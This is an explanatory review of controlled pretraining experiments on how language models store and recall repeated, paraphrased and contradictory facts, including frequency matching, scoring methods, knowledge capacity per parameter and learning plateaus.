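# How language models absorb repeated and contradictory facts: evidence from controlled pretraining experiments

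## What the experiments control and how they measure a learned fact

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, called a corpus, which supplies most of the facts the finished model can state, such as capitals, birth dates and company founders. Some facts appear in a single document and others in hundreds of thousands, and sometimes the documents disagree. For example, two websites may give different birthplaces for the same singer, or an old page may name a chief executive who has since left. To find out what a model retains in each case, researchers usually train their own on made-up facts and test copies saved during training.

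### How training works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a document. The penalty for each prediction is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss is one bit if that token had probability 1/2, two bits if it had probability 1/4, and zero if it had probability 1.

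The software then computes the gradient, which is the direction to move each of the model's weights (its millions or billions of adjustable numbers) to lower the loss. Shifting all the weights slightly in that direction is one gradient step. Each step uses a batch of many text sequences, and a full pass through the corpus is an epoch. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Researchers can test a checkpoint or resume training from it on different data.

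The effect of a single text is spread over multiple training steps, because most training software blends each gradient with those from earlier steps. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, therefore looked for a passage's peak effect within the 50 steps after the model trained on it.

The loss is also an average over all tokens, and rare facts make up very few of them. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained the same small model on invented biographies twice, once with 16-bit arithmetic and once with a simulated 4-bit format. The final losses differed by half a percent, but the 4-bit model needed 1.32 times as many exposures to recall the same facts. An exposure is one occasion on which the model trains on a text that states the fact. The corpus had equal numbers of people with 1, 2, 4 and so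 on up to 256 biographies each, so the ninth of the people with 256 biographies supplied half of all the tokens that carried facts. A model can do well on that half and lag on the rest with little effect on the average loss, so these experiments test facts directly.

### Why researchers invent facts

An alternative to controlled experiments is to count how often a fact appears in the public training corpus of a real model. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this at scale in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. When they read a sample of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, so the count only roughly measures exposures to the fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026),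 in *The Future of Facts*, consider the frequency of any particular fact hard to estimate even with access to the whole corpus.

Even a perfect count of how often a fact appears would not show that repetition is why a model gets it right. Facts that are frequent on the web also tend to be older, to be worded in more ways, to appear in more encyclopedias and newspapers, and to be true, and any of these could be the reason. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model completing "Barack Obama was born in". The model may ignore the word "born" and pick the place that occurs most often alongside Obama's name, which in their example is Chicago. Retraining the model on an altered corpus would test this directly, but they judged that highly impractical for large models. They instead estimated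 the effects from existing data using an explicit causal diagram, and the estimates depend on that diagram being right.

Kandpal and colleagues retrained one 4.8-billion-parameter model after deleting every document they had matched to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. The deletion addresses the concern that questions about rare facts are just harder, but it removes varied wordings, sources and dates as well as reducing the number of relevant documents.

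Web text also makes it hard to tell how a model learned a fact. A model that correctly answers "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" may have extracted the answer from a biography, or it may have trained on that question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating biographies of 100,000 fictional people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta. Each biography states six such attributes in six sentences, and the software picks each sentence from about 50 templates. It draws the attributes independently, except that the employer determines the city of work, so Anya's university gives no clue to her birthday. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted the method and note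 its advantage that testing a fact that cannot be derived from the others measures recall separately from reasoning.

The experimenter can set the number of exposures, the wording, the order and the contradictions one at a time, but the resulting prose is artificial. To make the prose less artificial, *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) presents invented events as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. It also excludes any question that a strong model could answer without the documents. Even so, some of its results suggest that models were learning the general patterns of the fictional texts more than the individual facts in them.

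### The main designs

Training from scratch gives the most control, because the experimenter knows every exposure the model has had. Allen-Zhu and Li did this, as did Lu and Zhang, who also ran a version with the biographies of 20,000 people scattered through a billion tokens of web text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) applies the method to contradictions by training models on mathematics problems that appear with both correct and incorrect solutions. Most of these models are small, though, and many of the corpora contain little besides the test material.

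To inject new facts into a partly trained model, Chang and colleagues resumed normal training from checkpoints of OLMo, whose developers published its intermediate weights and the exact order of its training data. Every 100 steps, they replaced part of a batch with passages about invented entities. Some passages appeared ten times word for word (duplicates), some ten times in fresh wording (paraphrases), and some only once. At each step, they tested the model on 1,800 probes, which are sentences with the answer removed. A third of the probes matched a training sentence exactly, a third reworded one, and a third required the model to combine several sentences.

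In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) used continued pretraining, in which a model that has finished its original training gets further next-token training on new documents. They paired well-known facts with plausible falsehoods, such as "the fastest animal is the cheetah" with "the fastest animal is the tiger", and set the falsehoods' share of the new documents at 10, 50, 90 or 100%. The model had already trained on an unknown number of texts about cheetahs, so these percentages don't give the falsehoods' share of all the texts it trained on. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using invented people. For each of 1,000 names, five biographies in one style gave one set of details and five in another style gave a conflicting set.

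A reordering experiment keeps the texts fixed and changes only their sequence. For *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) wrote 1,000 records for each of 25,000 invented people, covering the years 2000 to 2024, during which their employers change. They trained models on six versions of this corpus, with the records either in chronological order or shuffled, and with the year stated in all, half or none of them.

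Counting facts in real corpora remains useful alongside all this, as the one approach that covers models trained for ordinary use on ordinary text.

### The lowest loss when texts disagree

Suppose ten texts in a corpus state where an invented person was born. Seven give Oslo and three give Turin. These are two versions of the fact, incompatible values for the same attribute, and nothing else in the texts distinguishes the two groups. Call the probability the model gives to Oslo *p* and let Turin have the rest. The average loss on the answer is then

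L(p) = −0.7 log₂ p − 0.3 log₂(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is zero where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which means p = 0.7. At that point the loss is 0.881 bits per answer. An even split would give a loss of 1 bit, and a model 90% sure of Oslo would have a loss of 1.10 bits because it does badly on the Turin texts. A model completely certain of Oslo would have infinite loss on the first Turin text. By the same calculation, the loss for any number of versions is lowest under frequency matching, where each version has a probability equal to its share of the training statements about that fact.

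The greedy answer is the one a model produces when it always takes its most probable next token. Here it is Oslo every time (assuming each city is a single token), and it would still be Oslo if the texts were split 51 to 49 in its favor. A model can therefore record the disagreement exactly and still never give the minority version in its greedy answers.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect something like frequency matching after pretraining. It shows that if a model's probabilities for a large group of likely statements are too high or too low overall, rescaling them would lower the loss, so training should not settle there. The paper reprints consistent measurements on GPT-4, whose stated probabilities matched its success rate well before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred outputs,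 and less well afterwards. But this is a property of averages, and because errors on individual facts can cancel, a model can pass such a test while giving the wrong split for most contested birthplaces. For any particular fact, frequency matching is a baseline to compare a model against, and whether models meet it has to be tested.

Suppose the seven Oslo texts now begin "According to the Gazette" and the three Turin texts begin "According to the Courier". A model that uses these source labels can give Oslo probability 1 after the first opening and Turin probability 1 after the second, which reduces the loss to zero. A less reliable label reduces the loss by a smaller amount. If one of the Turin texts named the Gazette instead, the lowest possible loss would be 0.435 bits. Li and colleagues used invented newspaper names as labels. In another run they used volume numbers of a single periodical,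 below 1,000 for one version and above 1,000 for the other. Dates can also serve as labels, and Zhao and Zhu calculate how much knowing the year reduces the loss.

If every training text has a label, the loss does not directly constrain what the model outputs when the question is asked without a label.

The calculation also describes the best possible predictions, which training may not reach. A model with a finite number of weights can store only so many facts, so it may never learn a separate probability for some of them. Training also proceeds batch by batch, and Chang and colleagues saw the probability of an injected fact jump after the model trained on its passage, then fall as the model trained on other text. The formula does not account for order. The optimum is p = 0.7 whether the Turin texts come first, last or in between, but a model that trains on them last may well give Turin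 a higher probability than the optimum. The formula also treats each fact separately, while a real model uses the same weights for every fact. If the Gazette's details about other people usually recur elsewhere in the corpus, that regularity may shift the prediction about this person too.

### Contradictions, outdated values and random errors

Experiments on conflicting texts use three kinds of conflict, and the baseline has different consequences for each.

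A plain contradiction gives two fixed values for the same fact, at most one of which can be true, as with the two birthplaces. Experiments differ in how much of the text conflicts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) defines a conflict as two biographies of one person that differ in only one element. In the data of Li and colleagues, everything but the name differs, so a model could fit the two texts much as it would fit texts about two people with the same name.

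Zhao and Zhu's invented people change employers, so an outdated answer was once correct. A question that names a year is scored against that year's employer, or employers if the person changed jobs that year. For a question without a year, Zhao and Zhu count only the latest employer as correct. Frequency matching would favour the employer that appears in the most records, which may be one the person left long ago.

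When errors are random, no single wrong answer consistently competes with the true one. Suppose three of ten texts give a person's true birthplace and the other seven each give a different wrong one. A model that matches these frequencies assigns probability 0.3 to the true birthplace and 0.1 to each wrong one, so its greedy (most probable) answer is correct even though 70% of the texts are false. If the seven false texts all agreed, the greedy answer would be false. Krestnikov's corpora include both wrong solutions that vary unpredictably and wrong solutions that follow one consistent rule.

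### Ways of scoring an answer

The most sensitive measure is the log probability of the correct answer after a probe sentence. If that probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the gain is 6.6 bits, but the greedy answer usually stays the same because another answer is still more likely. Chang and colleagues needed this sensitivity to measure the effect of a single exposure. Zucchet and colleagues use the corresponding loss and compare it with the loss of a model that has learned how common each value is in the population but nothing about individuals. For the birth dates in Allen-Zhu and Li's dataset, which have 67,200 equally likely possibilities, that baseline is about 16 bits. A model with a lower average loss has learned something about particular people.

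Recall, or accuracy, is how often the top answer is right. Lu and Zhang score only the first token of each value. This shortcut seems harmless in their case, because scoring the whole value changed the exposure ratios in their main comparison by at most 0.07.

When there are two versions of a fact, the common test is to compare the probabilities the model gives them. Li and colleagues report the percentage of test statements in which one version gets a higher probability than the other, and Churina and colleagues use the difference between the two log probabilities. Length can distort these comparisons because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer answer usually gets a lower one. Churina and colleagues add up the log probabilities of all the tokens and describe the result as comparable across lengths. That is not true in general, though few of their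 answers have more than one token.

The distortion is larger when the false claim has many versions. Dividing the probability of the true version by the total probability of all versions, including the true one, corrects for this. The table applies several measures to a model that exactly matches the frequencies in its training data and has no added bias toward any version.

| Ten training texts | Greedy answer | True version against one false version | True version's share of all versions |
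|---|---|---|---|
| 7 true, 3 with the same false value | true | true wins, 70% to 30% | 70% |
| 3 true, 7 with the same false value | false | false wins, 70% to 30% | 30% |
| 3 true, 7 with different false values | true | true wins, 75% to 25% | 30% |

In the last row, the true version wins the pairwise test comfortably while holding less than a third of the probability. The effect is also large in trained models. In one of Krestnikov's models, trained on equal numbers of correct and randomly wrong solutions, the correct solution beat the error in the corpus in 87.4% of pairs. It held 77.6% of their combined probability, but only 59.0% when the total included every error the generator could have written. A pairwise win rate should therefore be given little weight unless there is only one false version.

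All these scores can be measured on sentences much like the training text, and a model may complete such a sentence without being able to use the fact elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li test for this by changing the format from biographies to questions. They train the model on everyone's biography, then on questions about half of the people, and test it with questions about the other half. In a simpler check, Zucchet and colleagues hold back some sentence templates for each person and score the model on those.

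The test format can also change which training text gives the best results. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) compares kinds of training text for the model OLMo-2 7B. On questions that require inference, a mixture of textbooks, blogs and question-and-answer pages gave the best results by log probability, while textbooks alone gave the best results by multiple choice.

Davidson and colleagues taught several models an invented fact, then trained them further on texts in which the answer had changed. When asked an open question, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether a proposed answer was correct, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. An experimenter who scored only the open questions would conclude that the new answer had completely replaced the old one.

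## Synthetic-corpus experiments on repeating and rewording a fact

A language model can recite a text almost perfectly and still fail to answer a simple question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this with their 100,000 invented people. In the simplest version of their corpus, each person has one biography, with six sentences in a fixed order. They trained a model with 124 million weights on this corpus for 540 passes, so it saw only duplicates after the first pass. By the end, it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy, which shows that duplicates are enough for a model to learn to recite a text.

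Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people. (Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training on a particular task.) The model learned those answers almost perfectly. But its average accuracy was 9.7% on the same questions about the other half, even though it had learned their biographies just as well. More than half of that average came from birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time. Birth dates always come directly after the name in the biographies. A larger model that made 1,350 passes through the corpus also failed.

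Changing the biographies made a large difference, with the same model and training settings:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on people held out of the question training |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

The middle rows suggest that varying the order of the sentences mattered more than varying their wording, although later papers usually cite the increase from 9.7% to 96.6% as evidence that paraphrasing helps.

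### How varied text ties a fact to a name

Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to find out where in a biography the model works out each attribute. They also allowed a small adjustment to the model's input layer. If a probe can identify Anya Forger's employer from the activations just after her name, the model has associated the employer with her name.

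With one biography per person, the probe's accuracy for the employer was about 2% until the token directly before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, accuracy was close to 100% for all six attributes before any of them had appeared. Across the corpora, the accuracy of another probe, which received only the person's name, closely tracked how well the fine-tuned model answered questions.

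The likely reason is that a fixed order lets the model predict the employer from details other than the name. The text before "Meta" always contains Anya's birth date, home town, university and subject as well as her name. Each birth date belongs to only one or two of the 100,000 people on average, so the date predicts the employer nearly as well as the name does. A model can reach a low loss by learning that a person born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works for Meta, but a question that gives only Anya's name contains neither detail. When the order varies, only the name always comes before the employer.

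Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with a corpus in which the birth date always came before the birth city, while the position of other biographical details varied. The probes predicted the city much better once the date had appeared. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) gives a related explanation based on attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when a model predicts the next one. In its experiments, tokens associated with few possible answers got more attention, which would favor a name over the stock phrases around it.

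### Learning from facts about other people

Rewording some facts in a corpus may help a model answer questions about other facts that appear in only one wording. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. In a more natural corpus of biographies written by the language model Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

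This effect has limits. The celebrities were half of the population and accounted for five of every six biographies. The extra text also had to resemble the biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li used encyclopedia articles and books instead, the model improved at English but still did poorly on questions about people.

Questions can have a similar effect if they come early enough. When the training data included questions about half of the people from the start, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with a single biography per person. However, four in five training entries were questions, far more than in an ordinary corpus.

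Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that a model trained on duplicates may never learn to extract the facts through fine-tuning. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found a case where a model did learn to. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, for 20 passes on 100 facts for each of five relations. Each fact was a string such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a token with no meaning. They then fine-tuned the model for one pass on 50 of the facts, using a single ordinary wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?". Average accuracy on meaningful prompts was 36% before fine-tuning, and it reached 76% afterwards on facts outside the fine-tuning set.

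For one relation, book authorship, the model correctly answered 76% of differently worded prompts about the memorized facts after eight passes over just one fact in one wording. More rote repetition also helped. With 50 facts in the fine-tuning set, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after three passes of memorization and 98% after 20.

Exact copies of a fact can therefore be enough for a model to recall it in new words, given some training on how to answer. Two differences may explain why Wu and colleagues succeeded where Allen-Zhu and Li failed. Wu and colleagues' strings have only a meaningless token between the name and the answer, so the model has no birth date or university to rely on. Qwen had also already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, while Allen-Zhu and Li started from random weights. Neither paper tests which difference matters more.

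### How much variety helps

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, varied the number of contexts for each fact while keeping its total exposures about the same. They trained a very small model on an artificial language. Each fact was a pair of tokens, and each context was a template, a random sequence of filler tokens with two slots for the pair. Each of the 100 facts appeared in one to nine of the ten templates during training, and the researchers tested the model on that fact in the remaining templates.

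With only one or two templates per fact, the model learned to recall the fact in those templates but usually failed in new ones, and longer training did not help. However, in one set of templates that all had their slots in the same two positions, low variety mostly just slowed learning.

High variety also slowed learning. After 3,000 training steps, facts with an intermediate number of templates had the best recall in new contexts, but those with the most templates had caught up by 16,000 steps. Spreading a fact's exposures over many wordings may therefore do more harm than good when the fact has few exposures in total.

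Results from larger models are mixed. Chang and colleagues injected passages into partly trained models and found that the models learned facts less well from paraphrases than from duplicates, but forgot duplicates faster. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* attributes the disagreement with Allen-Zhu and Li to batch size. Its experiments gave OLMo-2 models further training on recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports, with the same number of tokens about each document in every condition. At a batch size of 64, repeating the original document improved a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on inference questions for about 20 exposures and then lowered them. Mixing the original with nine paraphrases kept improving the scores for about 40 exposures. At a batch size of 256, where each step included more unrelated text, duplicates and the mixture led to similar inference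 scores, and duplicates were slightly better for factual recall in two of the models.

Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences and Chang and colleagues used 2,048, which is consistent with the batch-size explanation. But the batch-size experiment covered only six documents, and the two earlier studies differ in many other ways. For instance, Allen-Zhu and Li trained for hundreds of passes over a corpus that contained only biographies.

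The same paper found a larger benefit from auxiliary views, its term for textbooks, blogs and question-and-answer pages about each document. In a test that resumed OLMo-2 7B's original pretraining with batches of 1,024, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts started at 34.3%. It rose to 37.2% with duplicates, 37.5% with paraphrases added and 42.3% with auxiliary views alone. The auxiliary views contained the exact answer phrases less often than the original documents did, so extra exposure to those phrases does not explain the gain.

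Duplicates did better on sentences close to the original wording, where the model gave the missing phrase a higher probability after training on the original document than after training on auxiliary views alone. The advantage of auxiliary views also depended on model size, and the 1-billion-parameter model gained little from them.

### Storing a fact and retrieving it

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on biographies and then fine-tuned them on questions, so their results don't show what effect varied statements would have without any training on questions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) designed an experiment to separate learning a fact from learning how to respond to a type of prompt (*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*).

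Jang and colleagues trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open research model, in two stages. In the first, both copies learned the capitals of 1,000 invented countries from the same number of tokens. One copy trained only on statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other trained on the same facts in five forms, which the researchers call request forms: the statement, a label ("Capital of A: B."), a question, a dialogue and an instruction.

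In the second stage, both copies trained on identical text about 1,000 new countries, with every fact written as a statement. Each fact had about eleven exposures, spread through ordinary encyclopedia text. Because this stage was the same for both, any difference in how well they retrieved the new facts must come from the first stage. The researchers tested 300 of the new facts with several prompts and recorded the share of correct greedy answers:

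| Test prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |

Both copies had learned the facts, but the statement-only copy could not produce them as entries in a list. Its score on the list format stayed at 0.000 in all eight runs, even with four times as much training in the second stage. Changing the colon at the end of the list prompt to "is" raised the score to 0.948. In a wider test of 16 prompts, accuracy depended on how many of the prompt's final words matched the training sentence, averaging 0.02 when one word matched and 0.97 when four did.

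The first stage helped even when its facts were false or were not about capitals. The later score on the list format was 0.639 after a first stage that paired countries with the wrong capitals, and 0.900 after one that covered currencies.

Jang and colleagues then tested whether paraphrases could replace request forms. The first stage used only statements. In the second stage, they wrote a small share of the new facts in the five request forms and the rest as statements. None of the 300 facts they evaluated was in that share. With no facts in request forms, accuracy on the list format was 0.000. It rose to 0.122 with 1% of the facts in request forms, 0.381 with 5% and 0.744 with 20%. When they instead reworded 5% of the facts as other statements, such as "A's capital is B", accuracy was 0.003.

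This is strong evidence that rewording some statements does not teach a model to answer in a new format, but it does not show that paraphrasing is useless for recall. The paraphrases covered only about 50 facts, while Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of everyone, or of half the people in the celebrity experiment. The list format also differs from one of the trained request forms, "Capital of A:", mainly by a dash. Scores improved much less on the two prompts least like the trained forms, "X's capital is" and "X capital:". The model's earlier training matters as well. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.603 on the list format after training on statements only, probably because it already handled such lists better.

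Jang and colleagues also found where retrieval fails. They took the model's internal activation just before the answer to a statement prompt and copied it into the same position in a list prompt. Accuracy on list prompts rose from 0.000 to 0.963. An activation from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, at 0.951, so the activation was not supplying the answer. The model had stored the capitals, but the colon in the list prompt kept it from retrieving them.

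Training can create the link without new wording. While training the model on the statements, the researchers shifted this activation toward the state that other request forms produce, then removed the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 0.024 to 0.943.

In other cases a model may store a separate copy of a fact for each format. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained models on web text in which the same words could appear in any of several vocabularies with no tokens in common. With eight vocabularies, a 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many steps as with one to reach the same loss. This is an extreme case, since real paraphrases share many words. But when Howe and Wingate trained models on biographies and questions about the same people, the two formats still competed for the model's capacity. The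 ordinary model did worse than one that used a separate vocabulary for each format. They also cite a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues in which leading models could recite many facts in an encyclopedia-like passage but not when asked about them.

### Using a fact in reasoning

Duplicates are least effective when a model has to draw a conclusion from a fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on the same sentence in two formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and answers, and consequences of the fact.

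The researchers then asked questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion (the vessel would melt), while lenient grading also accepted answers that stated the fact but did not answer the question. After training on repeated statements, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy, so the models could often state the fact but not use it. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. When the repeated training was increased from 24 steps to 192, recall stayed high, but accuracy on questions that required reasoning did not consistently improve.

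The varied examples included some worked consequences, which could have given the models practice at the test. O'Neill and colleagues therefore ran a version with 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. That version still reduced the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4.

Models also forgot less when trained on varied examples. After learning twenty facts one after another, a model correctly answered 46% of questions about the first nineteen if all its training used varied examples, but 1% if all of it used repeated statements. In a follow-up experiment, the difference came from how the later facts were taught. Accuracy on an earlier fact was between 44% and 48% when the later facts used varied examples and 8% or 9% when they used repeated statements, regardless of how the model had learned the earlier fact. Repeating one sentence also changed the weights more than the same number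 of steps on varied examples, which the researchers note could explain part of the effect.

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) found that a model can reason poorly with facts even after training on several wordings of each. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts about countries, their capitals and the animals those cities are famous for, stating each fact in ten different ways. The model answered every simple question correctly but scored 38.8% on questions that combined two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. It also gave the capital's name nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". This suggests it had learned which words occur together but little about how they were related.

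The researchers then used passages that never stated the facts directly. For example, a passage might give several cities different colors and say that the capital of Andoria is green, so the model has to infer which city is the capital. Accuracy on the two-fact questions rose to 92.5%. Some of the gain may come from practice at this kind of inference, since the test requires a similar one.

The results of Zhang and colleagues seem to conflict with those of O'Neill and colleagues, whose restatements were enough to close most of the gap. This may be because O'Neill and colleagues included questions among their restatements, while the ten wordings Zhang and colleagues used were all statements. The tests also differed. A question about Zorvathine combines one new fact with something the model had already learned, while a question about Andoria's animal combines two new facts.

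*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* found the same weakness with real documents. In the test that resumed OLMo-2 7B's pretraining, accuracy on multiple-choice questions requiring inference started at 41.3%. It was 42.1% after training on duplicates and 41.7% with paraphrases added, but 50.9% after training on auxiliary views alone.

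## Synthetic-corpus experiments on frequency and storage capacity

A model has a fixed number of weights in which to store the facts in its corpus and everything else it learns from the text. In some experiments with invented biographies, the model doesn't have enough capacity to store all the facts, while in others it has ample capacity but still learns almost nothing about the people in the corpus.

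### Counting facts in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model can hold in Part 3.3 of their *Physics of Language Models* series (2024). They value each fact at the number of bits it takes to pick the right answer out of all the possible ones. For one invented person, the attributes come to 47.6 bits:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
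| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The city of work adds nothing because the employer determines it.

The number of these bits a model has stored is the total minus its loss on the tokens that carry facts. If one person's attributes contain 47.6 bits and the model's total loss on them is 7.6 bits, it has stored 40 bits about that person. The stored bits also include what the model has to learn about which names are in use. The capacity ratio is all the stored bits divided by the number of weights, or parameters.

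For a corpus of 100,000 people, the attributes contain 4.76 million bits. There are 160 million possible names, so each person's name adds log₂(160,000,000 / 100,000), or 10.64 bits. The names therefore add 1.06 million bits, bringing the total to 5.82 million.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million synthetic people, with 1,000 exposures per person. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Whenever the corpus required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned nearly all of it. The minimum safe number of parameters is therefore the number of bits the corpus requires divided by 1.8, which is about 3.2 million for 100,000 people.

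Limited capacity does not explain why GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, failed to answer questions about 100,000 people after training on one biography each. Allen-Zhu and Li count 88 million parameters in it after excluding the unused part of its vocabulary, and that is 27 times the minimum.

Varied wording does not use up extra capacity either. Models trained on one fixed biography per person, repeated 1,000 times, had a slightly lower capacity ratio than models trained on fresh wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to capacity wasted on memorizing sentence structures. The ratio also stayed near 2 in other model designs and with the trained weights rounded to 8 bits each, but it fell to 0.7 at 4 bits per weight.

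Other estimates of capacity per parameter differ somewhat. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for synthetic sequences, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports about 2.2 for its larger sets of facts, counting embedding weights. The finding that capacity grows in proportion to model size seems better established than any one of these values, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) replicated it.

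Allen-Zhu and Li predict, at 2 bits per parameter, that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than they estimate English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. This prediction assumes about 1,000 exposures to every fact and a corpus that contains little besides those facts.

### Fewer exposures and junk biographies

With 100 exposures per person instead of 1,000, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, a model would need nearly 6 million parameters to store the facts about the 100,000 people. Cutting exposures by a factor of ten therefore only halves the storage per parameter, as long as the corpus contains nothing but biographies.

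Allen-Zhu and Li next diluted the corpus. One token in eight came from the biographies they wanted the model to learn, and the rest came from "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. Even so, with 100 exposures to each useful biography, the junk reduced the capacity ratio for the useful facts by up to a factor of 20. More training recovered most of the lost capacity. Compared with 100 exposures without junk, the ratio was lower by a factor of 3 after 300 exposures and by a factor of 1.3 after 1,000.

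The harm depended on the kind of text that filled the other seven-eighths. When Allen-Zhu and Li filled that share with repeated biographies of just 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as it did without those biographies. A likely reason is that the model soon learns the 1,000 biographies completely, after which they produce little loss and hardly change the weights. Biographies of an endless supply of new people keep producing large losses that the model cannot reduce.

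Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography also reduced the loss in capacity, from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 after 100 exposures, and eliminated it after 300. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page. The model was not told which biographies were worth learning, so it must have learned this from the repetition that followed the token. The experiment does not show what changed inside the model.

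### The plateau before recall begins

Capacity describes what a model can store after a long training run. Zucchet and colleagues tracked how facts are learned during training, using a model with 44 million non-embedding parameters. By default, it trained for 16,000 steps on biographies of 64,000 people, or about 32 exposures per person. By the counting method used above, these biographies contain less than 5 million bits of information, so the model had ample room to store them.

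The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each city, university and employer was. Its loss then stayed level for a long stretch, with accuracy near zero. The model began to learn which values belonged to which person only after this plateau.

The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often per step, so recall seems to have begun after roughly the same number of exposures per person, regardless of how many people there were. This supports a statistical explanation, in which the model must train on several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the birthplace is the same whenever the name appears. Zucchet and colleagues also consider an optimization explanation, in which training slows in a flat region of the loss.

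During the plateau, the model builds the circuits it later uses for recall. To complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", it has to combine the parts of the name, retrieve what its feed-forward layers store under that name, and select the birthplace rather than the employer. Earlier work traced the selection to late attention layers. Until those layers attend to the name, the error signal from predicting the wrong city spreads over irrelevant words, and the model is slow to associate the city with the person.

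Zucchet and colleagues tested whether attention delays learning. They trained a reference model, saved checkpoints, and then trained a new model from scratch that used one checkpoint's attention patterns instead of its own. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. With patterns from steps 500 and 1,000, it learned more slowly than with untrained patterns, probably because early training directs attention toward the words that indicate the type of attribute and away from the name. This is good causal evidence that attention delays learning, although the three phases also appeared in a recurrent model without attention.

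### Why an uneven distribution can help

If the circuits work for everyone, the model can learn them from a few frequent people and then use them for the rest. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by giving the person at rank *i* a frequency proportional to *i* to the power −α. At α = 0 everyone is equally frequent, and a higher α concentrates the exposures on fewer people. The plateau was shortest at α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. At higher α it lengthened again, probably because the model overfitted to the most frequent people.

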